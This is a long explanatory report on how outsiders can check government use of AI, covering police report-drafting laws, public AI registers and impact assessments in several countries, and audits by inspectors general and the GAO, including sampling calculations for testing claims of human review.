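In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national-security systems. AGORA, a database of AI policies, reproduces it as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The framework banned some uses and designated others as high-impact. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks in writing, assign clear human accountability, train operators and guard against automation bias. They also had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory and review how long they kept data.

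The framework called for "appropriate documentation and reporting" but did not require a log for each decision. If the military had complied fully, an overseer would have learned which systems it used and what risks it had foreseen, but might still have had no record of what an officer saw before approving a target.

President Trump rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses earlier administrations of slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also ordered a new governance policy with reporting requirements, due within 90 days, by early September. No public version had appeared by early December. A classified annex was due at the same time, so some of the new rules may never be public.

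*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the US privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum offers no comparable framework for protecting rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. Both could be right, since a government can become more careful about AI security while requiring less paperwork on rights. The change matters less than it seems for reconstructing a single decision, because the old framework did not guarantee the necessary record either.

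The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, wrote in a March 2026 notice that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can develop guidance for it (ISOO 2026).

### The first drafts of police reports

Some US police forces use software that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The best-known product is Axon's Draft One. The officer edits the draft and signs it. Supporters say the software saves officers time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

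The dispute is over whether the draft is saved. Suppose the camera records a scuffle, the software writes that the suspect "threw" a bag, and the officer signs the report. A year later, the officer testifies that the suspect may have dropped the bag and that the software chose the word. If nobody saved the draft, the defence can't check whether the officer is telling the truth. EFF, the digital-rights group that sued over the Medicare trial, accuses the makers of these tools of deliberately obscuring which parts of a report the AI wrote.

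California responded with Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* described it as the first US state law requiring officers to disclose the use of generative AI to draft a report. According to PolicyRisk's *SB 524*, the report must name the AI program and carry a prominent notice, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage used to create the report.

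A defence lawyer who has the footage, the first draft and the signed report can work out which words came from the software and whether the recording supports them. EFF made the same argument when the bill became law, adding that judges and auditors would benefit too. A force could also compare drafts with final reports across a year. If officers signed most drafts unchanged, including drafts with obvious mistakes, that would be strong evidence against a claim that they reviewed them carefully.

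Some officers might fear that lawyers will treat the software's errors as the officer's own earlier, conflicting account. The law addresses this by counting only the signed report as the officer's statement.

The final version of California's SB 524 requires less than its sponsors first wanted. An April 2025 draft, reproduced by LegiPlex (2025), would have made the program retain every change and identify who made it. Later amendments narrowed the audit trail, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025). The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by AI", so the record includes the first and last versions but may omit the steps between them. An officer could ask the software for a second, more incriminating draft and leave no trace of the request.

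### Testing a denial at the Labor Relations Board

*Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, shows how far logs can support a claim that nobody used a system. It covers staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between US employers and workers. The audit does not concern AI, but a denial of AI use raises the same question of whether particular people used particular systems.

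On 14 April 2025 a member of the board's IT staff told Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in March, unlawfully entered the board's case files and possibly let foreign actors steal data. Board officials said instead that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April and that two employees joined the next day, under agreements that ran until 25 July. The two asked for access to all seven of the board's human-resources systems.

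The board created network accounts for the pair on 24 April and approved access to two of the systems. It never completed the other five requests because, officials said, the pair did not collect their laptops. GAO then checked the sign-in logs for the network accounts, which they would have used to reach the other systems, and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July.

This is good evidence because the auditors were independent of the board and looked at the logs themselves, and the uncollected laptops fit with the absence of sign-ins. The claim was also easier to check because it covered only two named people and their own accounts over about 14 weeks. The logs could not rule out someone working through a colleague's account, and GAO's report describes no separate test of whether the board's logs were complete.

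GAO was much less successful in determining what the accounts allowed their users to do. Board documents indicated that one employee's account could edit user profiles and purge documents in the personnel-file system, while the other's could only read them. GAO couldn't verify this because the board had deleted the accounts in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. For three of the other systems, GAO had no paperwork to check because the two employees had requested access only verbally.

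The board deleted the accounts during GAO's audit, which ran from April 2025 to April 2026. Closing the accounts of departed staff is normal security practice, so the deletion may have been routine. But exporting the account settings first would have preserved the evidence with little effort.

The audit also did not examine the central allegation. The IT worker's complaint concerned March and early April, and GAO excluded those weeks to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. That investigation was still open when GAO reported. The audit therefore does not prove that DOGE never entered the board's systems.

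### How records fail

GAO could rely on the sign-in logs because those two people had to use the board's own network. Officials often use AI outside such networks, such as in a chatbot on their own phones. There is a similar gap when managers agree over a private messaging app to follow the software's list. This problem is common enough that the National Archives' *AC 03.2026* (2026) reminds US agencies of separate guidance on records in such apps.

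Network logs can show whether office computers connected to chatbot sites, but they don't cover phones on a mobile connection. The AI company may still have a copy of the chat, which is harder for the agency to alter. But an outsider would need to know which account to ask about, and would usually need a court order to get that copy.

Other records are deleted when their retention period ends. The Birmingham police admitted about three months after the ban that they had used Copilot, within the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Other inquiries take longer. The AI Act does not cover the Minab strike of 28 February, but a log kept only for the Act's minimum period would have expired on 28 August, before the UN mission published its findings on 17 September. A better rule for consequential decisions would keep records until the time for appeals has run out, and bar their deletion as soon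 as anyone opens an inquiry.

Deletions are easier to judge if the system records when each one happened, who made it and which rule allowed it. A tamper-evident log, which reveals any later change to its entries, makes deletions much harder to hide, but neither measure helps if nobody made a record of the decision.

Even an intact log usually captures AI outputs better than human reasoning. Agencies can require officials to write down their reasons, but busy people paste in stock phrases. An auditor can search for these phrases, and if 400 files contain the identical sentence "evidence reviewed, agree with recommendation", the auditor can learn very little from the reasons given. Stock reasons are harder to detect when officials ask a chatbot to write a different, plausible reason for each case. The "human reasons" in the file are then also AI output, and only the chatbot's own logs would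 reveal this.

Asking officials to decide before they see the AI's recommendation gives better evidence, but it takes extra time on every case, so agencies may want to do it only for a random sample.

### The case against heavy logging

Cost is the most common objection to keeping these records. The EU postponed its rules partly because of the compliance burden, and the California law may require the state to reimburse local forces for their expenses. Storage is a small part of the cost. An office that handles 1,000 recommendations a day and saves five megabytes for each, enough for the text and a few screenshots, needs about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Staff time costs far more, because people have to secure the records, find the right ones and remove other people's details before release. An agency can limit that work by keeping full records only for consequential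 decisions and light logs for everything else.

Logging also threatens privacy. Anna's record contains six months of her bank deposits, and a log of every click allows managers to monitor staff minute by minute. Data protection law rightly discourages agencies from holding such material indefinitely. But Anna would also lose the most if the city deleted it before her appeal. The city could store a reference to the bank data instead of another copy, restrict who may open the file, and set a firm deletion date after the appeal period. The reference is useful only if the original data is kept unchanged for as long as the record.

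The security objection is stronger. A complete log of a targeting system would show a foreign spy which sources the military trusts, how quickly it acts and which mistakes it tends to make. Much of that information is already in the targeting system, but a log gathers months of it in one place. Splitting the log between separate networks, or recording only times, versions and reference numbers, reduces the damage from a single theft but slows investigations. When a strike may have killed civilians, a log limited in these ways is still better than none, and the risk of theft is a reason to restrict who can read it.

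Heavy logging may also lead officials who know that their managers read every prompt to use AI on their own phones instead, leaving the agency with logs of only the least important use. Agencies can reduce that temptation by providing an approved tool that works well and by promising not to search its logs for minor faults, such as using the tool to plan a holiday. They would have to keep that promise, even though the logs would make such faults easy to find.

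## Public registers and algorithmic impact assessments

Agencies usually release logs only when forced to, but registers and impact assessments are meant to be public before anyone complains. A register (called an AI use-case inventory in the United States) is a published list of the AI systems an agency or government uses. An algorithmic impact assessment covers one system and describes its purpose, risks and safeguards.

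Suppose Anna's city published both a register and an impact assessment. She could learn from the register that the city has a fraud checker, which company built it and what data it uses. The assessment might include a promise that caseworkers will open a claimant's payslips before they end a benefit. Neither document would show what happened to her claim on 3 March. But she would know which records to ask for, and once the log showed that the caseworker never opened her payslips, she could hold the city to its promise.

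### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government introduced its algorithmic impact assessment scheme in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to publish an assessment before it uses an automated system in decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The assessment turns the department's answers to its questions into a score, which determines the safeguards the department must have.

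Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment, so a department can't avoid the assessment just because an official signs the decision. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even a system that only shows an officer a score or a summary. Software that only applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is exempt.

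The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The table gives the maximum score for each risk area and the points for an invented system that flags suspicious disability-benefit claims and recommends refusals.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
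| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 93 |

The department then adds up its points for safeguards, such as audit trails, bias tests and a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise the raw score stands.

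Suppose the department earns 60 points for safeguards, or 78% of the maximum. It gets no deduction, and the final score is 93 out of 169, or 55%, which puts the system in Level III, "high impact". With 62 points for safeguards, or 80.5%, the score would drop to 79.05 (93 × 0.85), or 47% of 169, which would put the system in Level II.

The two extra points have large consequences because each level carries its own duties. The table shows some of these duties under the directive as amended in April 2023.

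| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make the final decision | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

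If the department raised its safeguard score from 60 points to 62, it would no longer need a person to make the final decision on each disability claim. The same discount can move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II. The discount gives departments a reason to build safeguards, and reaching 62 points takes a lot of them, but a good audit trail is a poor substitute for a person who can refuse the software's recommendation.

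A worse flaw is that the Secretariat's instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that knows little about the software it bought can get a lower score, and therefore lighter duties, than one that investigated and found problems.

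Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments also contact and select their own reviewers, who can include paid contractors. Departments must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it, so outsiders may be able to see the reviewer's criticisms. Since the 2023 amendments, they have had to do so before launching the system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

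### An assessment of unemployment claims

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model for employment insurance shows how much an assessment depends on a department's own view of its work. New information about a claim can require staff to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 of these recalculations arrive each year. The model predicts whether the benefit will rise, fall or stay the same, so the department can close the cases with no expected change and give officers the rest.

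The department used an older version of the questionnaire and got a raw score of 30, which put the model in Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, including four for using personal information. Five questions about the effects on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment added one point each, because the department answered "little to no impact" to each. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable. That answer may be reasonable, since the model handles terminated or dormant claims, whose holders may be back in work.

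At Level I the department needed no outside review and no notice to claimants, but its published answers give outsiders something to question. According to the department, the model identifies unchanged claims accurately "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged are unchanged. In that case, closing 100,000 of them would leave about 10,000 with the wrong result, and some of those claimants would be getting too little money. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, which would not show how many it closes wrongly.

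The department also listed random manual checks and said officers would recalculate a claim if the client inquired. People who have never heard of the model have little reason to inquire. However, the department stated that it logs overrides and can identify which version of the system was used for each decision. An auditor can ask for the logs and the version, and if the logs don't exist, the published answers were false.

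Departments had published only 18 assessments by April 2024, according to the Canadian radio station CJME, while the researcher Joanna Redden had counted far more uses of AI in the federal government. The government said it requires assessments where AI "can have significant impacts", such as in administrative decisions. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for immigration systems. These totals can't show how many assessments departments failed to publish, because many of the uses Redden counted may never have needed one.

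### Canada's register

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) explains that the register draws on existing government data that departments had validated. It includes systems at stages from early research to full use.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and 24.4% of entries did not specify the data involved. The entries came from 42 organisations, while the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the missing organisations may use no AI, but outsiders can't tell them apart from organisations that use AI but didn't report it.

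The entries describe the technology much better than they describe the people who use it. The entry for one border agency tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, shows that it draws on 28 collections of personal data, the most of any system on the register. But Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what they do when it is wrong. Some entries describe a tool as experimental, while others describe classification or summarising without mentioning errors. Outsiders therefore can't use the register to test a claim that a person reviewed each case.

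Das and colleagues studied only the text of the register, so they can't say how well any department supervises its software. Their criticism may also be slightly premature. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa calls the dataset rough and describes it as a conversation starter for a public consultation. Scassa recommends adding links to each system's impact assessment and details of whether and when a person oversees the system. The consultation ended in March 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a second version.

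### The US inventories

US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses at least once a year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 105%, but ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at about 2,133, which makes the increase 69%.

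Late reporting probably explains the difference. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) noted that the first consolidated list for 2024 left out the departments of Transportation and Education, which were to be added in 2025. If late entries account for the whole gap, about 376 uses, or more than one in six, were missing from the first list. Anyone who checked it in December 2024 could have wrongly concluded that an agency didn't use a particular tool.

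The growth also reflects changes in what agencies choose to report. NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, an increase of roughly 2,260%, which implies a total of about 18 the year before. Asked whether the overall rise came from better reporting or from new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." GAO had already told fifteen agencies to correct or complete their inventories.

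#### High-impact uses

The most important label in the US inventory is "high-impact". The April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test and monitor tools with this label, assess their effects and let people appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that republishes agencies' entries, counts 445 high-impact uses. Only 16 of these uses list an appeal process. For each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies give no information.

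A blank field is weak evidence that a safeguard doesn't exist, as AI Analytics notes. Agencies also had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and most compiled their 2025 inventories before then. They will have much less excuse for blanks in the 2026 inventory.

Agencies decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it concluded that ELITE was not. The memorandum also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a safeguard for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt too. An outsider who wants to know whether a system had safeguards therefore needs to ask for any waiver as well as the inventory entry.

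Waivers and extensions can cover many systems. Under the Biden administration's earlier rules, the budget office gave agencies an extra year to comply for 206 AI uses, BABL AI reported. Agencies said they had trouble arranging independent evaluations and completing impact assessments. A US agency that completes an assessment may still not publish it. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, refused to release its own.

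### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. Government policy has required central departments to use it since 2024. It applies mainly to tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The template has fields for how the tool fits into the decision, what staff do with its output, what training they need and how people can appeal. Das and colleagues found that Canada's register mostly lacks this information.

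A complete British record would help check a claim that a tool only advised. If a department recorded that its tool rejects applications automatically, it could hardly tell a tribunal later that an official considered each one. But the template is for tools that an organisation has deliberately adopted, so it would not have revealed the Birmingham officer's unauthorised use of Copilot.

The Dutch register covers national and municipal government, and the public can search it. According to Scassa, it lists the specific data points that a system relies on. This would help someone like Anna, who could check an entry listing deposits over the past six months against her own statements but could do little with one that listed only "bank data."

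The Dutch register also contains 13 entries on policing, including face recognition and predictive policing, which tries to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. These entries show that a police force can publish some information about sensitive tools, though they can't show that the Dutch police disclosed everything.

### The EU's assessments and database

The EU's AI Act requires public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. The authority must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the regulator of the results.

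The Act does not require authorities to publish the full assessment, but they must put a summary of its findings in an EU database when they register their use of the system. For police, migration, asylum and border uses, the registration goes into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can see. A traveller therefore can't look up the software that flagged them at the border, but a regulator can compare the registration with what the border force is doing. Chiara and Galli, who study impact assessments in EU digital law, discuss outside controls separately from publication, and the secure section allows such controls without publication.

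A non-public record that a regulator can inspect is much better than no record, if the regulator uses its access. An affected person would still have to trust the regulator, much as the public had to trust the Home Affairs Committee when it withheld evidence about Birmingham.

The amendments that delayed the Act's logging rules also moved the assessment duty for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so outsiders will have few completed assessments to examine before then. Digital-rights groups had objected to the amendments, and EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) called them a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

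Disability groups also object to the amended rules on sensitive data. The EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position* reports their concern that developers and users of AI may process such data without consent to detect and correct bias. This affects the quality of assessments because an authority that doesn't know which claimants are disabled will struggle to show that its software treats them fairly. However, collecting that information exposes people to a different risk.

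### How much a missing entry proves

A missing entry is good evidence that an agency doesn't use a tool only if the register is nearly complete. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an agency uses AI for a certain kind of decision, and then finds no entry for it. If the register contains 80% of such systems, the chance falls to about 17%. If it contains only 30% of them, the chance is still about 41%.

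Outsiders can estimate a register's completeness by comparing it with their own list of systems. If campaigners find 100 systems in purchase contracts and job advertisements, and 60 of them are on the register, then the register covers roughly 60% of systems of that kind. It may cover a smaller share of the software that agencies build themselves, which often leaves no purchase contract. In Canada, 43.3% of the listed systems were built in-house.

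Even a complete register would contain little information about any single decision. An agency may list a tool that it has only tested, or that the official in a particular case never opened. Assessments have the same limit, because a department writes them about a system in general, often before anyone has used it on a real case. If the department promised in its assessment that a person would review every refusal, the promise is evidence of the intended procedure, but only logs or testimony can show whether anyone followed it.

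Published statements are most useful when an agency later changes its account. An agency that has described a score as a main factor in refusals will find it hard to persuade a court that the score was a minor detail. To show the inconsistency, outsiders need the version that was public at the time of the decision. Canadian departments must update an assessment when the system's scope or functions change, so a person refused a benefit in March may find a different document in November. Journalists and campaigners can preserve earlier versions by saving dated copies.

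### Why agencies leave uses out

Agencies often leave common office software out of public AI registers because listing every use would take too much work. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), called it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf products separately. Agencies could instead certify on a form that they use such products, though they still had to list any high-impact use individually. Canada's register leaves out AI in low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers.

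This is reasonable for spell checkers, but a general chatbot can also help cancel a grant or write a police report. An agency will list such a use only if it recognises it as high-impact, and managers may not know about it. Scassa suggests distinguishing between occasional and systematic use. An official who once asks a chatbot to summarise an article wouldn't need to report it, but a tribunal that routinely uses one to summarise evidence would. This would catch official practices without requiring an entry for every prompt, but it would still miss an official who secretly uses a chatbot in a single important case.

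Canada exempts systems that departments are only testing, so that its rules don't discourage experiments. The exemption ends when results affect real people, even in a small pilot. This limit seems sensible, since an experiment on old data can't take away anyone's benefits.

Some exclusions depend more on an organisation's legal status than on the risk to people. The Canadian directive doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces, though it does cover the Department of National Defence. It also exempts systems from before April 2020, unless a department significantly changes them. The AI register still lists a revenue agency tool for detecting fraudulent transactions, so the public can learn that the tool exists but isn't entitled to an assessment of it.

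Security is the most serious reason for leaving AI uses out of public registers, because details that help outsiders check a tool can also help fraudsters or hackers get round it. Scassa accepts that publishing some of these details would be against the public interest, but argues that transparency is especially important for face recognition and predictive policing.

The Canadian government accepts that secrecy often needn't be total. It exempts national-security systems from its directive, but in its guidance it asks departments to meet every requirement that wouldn't harm security. It also says that departments can sometimes publish an assessment, because the form is "designed to avoid the release of sensitive information". US reporting rules, by contrast, exempt the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from certifying even their ordinary commercial AI. The absence of a military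 tool such as Maven from the civilian inventory is therefore not evidence about whether it is used.

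## Audits by inspectors general and national audit offices

Auditors can read an agency's internal files, question its staff and examine individual cases without a lawsuit, whereas a register contains only what the agency chooses to publish. In the United States, most large agencies have an inspector general, an internal oversight official with a legal right to see the agency's records and a duty to report to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the whole federal government for Congress. Britain, the Netherlands and many other countries have national audit offices that do similar work for their parliaments.

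Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from private companies, so a software supplier that refuses to show its records to someone like Anna may have to show them to an auditor. But auditors can't overturn decisions. They publish findings and recommendations, and it is up to the agency, the legislature or a court to act on them.

### From a claim to a finding

Suppose auditors want to test the claim that a caseworker reviews every fraud recommendation in Anna's city. They start by confirming their legal right to the records, including any the supplier holds. Then they turn the claim into a question they can answer from the records, such as whether caseworkers opened the claimant's payslips before they pressed "confirm". They also need a standard to judge the answer against, which can come from a law or from the agency's own promises, like those in the city's impact assessment.

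GAO's audit standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence", meaning enough evidence that is both relevant and reliable. A log that auditors export themselves is more reliable than a summary prepared by the audited agency, and a manager's assurance is weaker still. Interviews are mainly useful for learning how staff do the work and which records exist.

The auditors then compare the log entries for a sample of cases with the claim. They might also enter a dummy case, click through it in a known order and check that the log captured every step. A log can look complete for real cases while missing whole categories of action, and a dummy case is an easy way to detect this.

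Before publishing, the auditors send the agency a draft. The agency can correct mistakes or produce records the auditors missed, and its reply usually appears in the final report. This makes the findings harder to dispute later, but it can add months and gives the agency early notice of criticism. After publication, the auditors keep each recommendation open until the agency supplies evidence that it has acted.

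### How many cases to check

Suppose the city ends 10,000 benefits a year, too many for anyone to read. Auditors therefore draw a random sample. If a share *f* of all cases contradicts the city's claim, a randomly drawn case has a probability of 1 − *f* of fitting it. The probability that all *n* cases in a sample fit the claim is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one contradiction is

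*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 2% of cases contradict the claim and the auditors draw 150, the probability that they find none is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. (The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the list. If it is a large part, the chance is slightly better.)

| Share of cases that contradict the claim | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
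|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same numbers. The size of the list hardly matters, so a sample of 150 is about as informative for a million decisions as for 10,000.

If the city claims that someone reviewed every case, one contradiction refutes the claim. If all 150 sampled cases fit the claim, the auditors can conclude that fewer than 2% of all cases probably contradict it. In a city that ends 10,000 benefits a year, almost 200 people could still have lost their benefit without the promised review.

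The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every contradiction in their sample. If the records reveal only half of them, the effective rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of finding one in 150 cases drops to 78%. Better logs can therefore improve the chance of finding a contradiction as much as a larger sample would.

The calculation doesn't work if the city picks the cases, because the city can hand over 150 files that support its claim, and the auditors will find no contradictions however many exist in the other files. The auditors should draw the sample themselves and give the city little time to tidy up the files. They should also refuse substitutes. If the city can't find six of the 150 files and offers six others, the auditors should report six cases without evidence, since the missing files may well be the worst ones.

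An incomplete list does similar damage and is harder to notice. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 decisions contradict the claim, but the list leaves out 500 decisions that staff handled in a separate spreadsheet, including 180 of the 200. Only 20 contradictions remain among the 9,500 listed decisions. A random sample of 150 then has a 27% chance of including at least one, compared with 95% if the list were complete.

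Auditors can test whether a list of decisions is complete by starting from evidence outside it. They could pick 100 stopped benefit payments from the city's bank records and check that each one appears on the list. This check is especially important for AI because agencies' lists of their own systems are often poor. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had left 65 of them off the public list because they were either too sensitive or research. GAO found that even the internal inventory was incomplete.

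### Chatbots in veterans' health care

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, gives staff two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA leaders told the department's inspector general that these tools were like search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them.

VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) called the comparison of chatbots to search engines flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chatbot can turn the transcript of an appointment into a new entry in the patient's medical record.

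The comparison mattered because it kept the chatbots out of the high-impact category. VA treats Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact. The department tests that tool before use and monitors it afterwards. It required neither for the chatbots, though some staff were using them for much the same job.

The inspectors' best evidence came from an app where staff share prompts they have found useful. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising information and six for other purposes. Even one prompt for drafting a note shows that the comparison with a search engine doesn't cover all use.

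But the prompts can't show how common such use was. Staff chose what to upload, and a prompt in the app may have produced one note or many. VA had no way to measure clinical use. The inspectors relied on interviews with leaders, internal documents and messages, and do not describe testing the notes in patients' records.

The inspectors also searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. But the form had no category for AI, and staff may classify an incident by what happened to the patient. The medical records also didn't mark which notes a chatbot had drafted. The search would probably have found nothing even if chatbots had harmed someone.

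The review began on 14 October 2025, but a government shutdown then stopped work for more than three weeks. The inspectors considered the risk serious enough to issue an early warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 15 January. The warning led VA to bring patient-safety staff into its oversight of AI and to plan an AI category for error reports. VA replied to the draft of the full report on 19 May, and the final version was published on 11 June. The department accepted two recommendations outright and one "in principle". Its target for all three is April 2027, 18 months after the review began, and staff can keep using the tools in the meantime.

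The inspectors also used AI. They ran interview transcripts and other evidence through Copilot Chat, one of the two tools under review, and wrote that they had checked its output against the originals. They also wrote that their office doesn't use AI as the principal basis for decisions. They are probably right, but readers have to trust them, just as patients have to trust a doctor who says the same about a clinical note.

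### Tax data and loan fraud

IRS managers and data scientists told the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration that they check data before using it in AI. When the inspectors asked for documents describing these tests, only one of five AI uses had them, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). IRS officials acknowledged that better documentation would probably help them manage risk, but they had not made it a priority.

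The inspectors established that nobody outside the team could confirm or repeat the checks, not that the IRS skipped them. They seem to have accepted from the interviews that the checks took place, which is generous, since staff have an obvious interest in saying so. The percentage is also imprecise. If the five were a random sample, four failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

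Inspectors found that some of the IRS's uses of AI still had no risk assessment, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). The IRS promised to finish impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact tools it was already using. It also agreed to standardise and document its data checks, and said it had already done so.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, had a longer history of poor reporting. FedScoop noted that in 2021 the SBA introduced a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programmes. According to the trade publication MeriTalk (2026), the agency published no AI inventory until March 2026, and that inventory had seven entries.

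In September the SBA's inspector general found that the list omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers told the inspectors that the pilot was not high-impact, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspectors disagreed. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud-prevention pilot.

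As with the border surveillance towers, the dispute is about the meaning of the rule, so access to the files won't settle it. An auditor could narrow it by tracking what happened to the flagged loans. If investigators opened cases on most of them and on hardly any others, it would be hard to argue that the flag had little effect. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. But the relevant one is only to improve the process for identifying high-impact uses, so the agency could comply without changing the pilot's label.

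### Audits in the Netherlands and Britain

The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further than most audit offices in testing individual systems. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms used by government bodies against basic requirements it had already published, and six did not meet them. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a tool that forecasts where and when crime is likely. Because the requirements were public, any government body could have run the same checks on its own software before the audit.

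Two years later the court asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the public Dutch register. Many of the 433 were experiments or still in development, so the gap is less serious than it sounds. But with so few systems listed, a missing entry is almost no evidence that an agency doesn't use a tool.

Britain's National Audit Office audits the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions every year, so it has regular reason to re-examine the same software. In 2023 it reported on a machine-learning model that flags possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department had tested the model for unfair treatment of some groups, but the results were largely inconclusive, partly because it knew too little about claimants' characteristics. Even with full access, the auditors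 could therefore establish that the department lacked good evidence that the model was fair, but not whether it was.

### GAO and DOGE

GAO's other 2026 audits of DOGE, the cost-cutting unit, examined who had access to which government systems and under what safeguards. Like the audit at the Labor Relations Board, they weren't about AI.

The Treasury gave the Government Accountability Office access, and the auditors checked whether the department's payments bureau had implemented 14 controls from federal security guidance. The bureau had fully implemented five of them, MeriTalk reported.

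According to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026), a DOGE employee could view and copy data from three payment systems without having completed the required security training. The Treasury also mistakenly gave the employee permission to change data in one system for a brief period, though GAO found that the employee did not use the system during that time. The employee sent unencrypted payment information to two DOGE colleagues at another agency, which the Treasury discovered only when it examined the employee's laptop after the employee had left.

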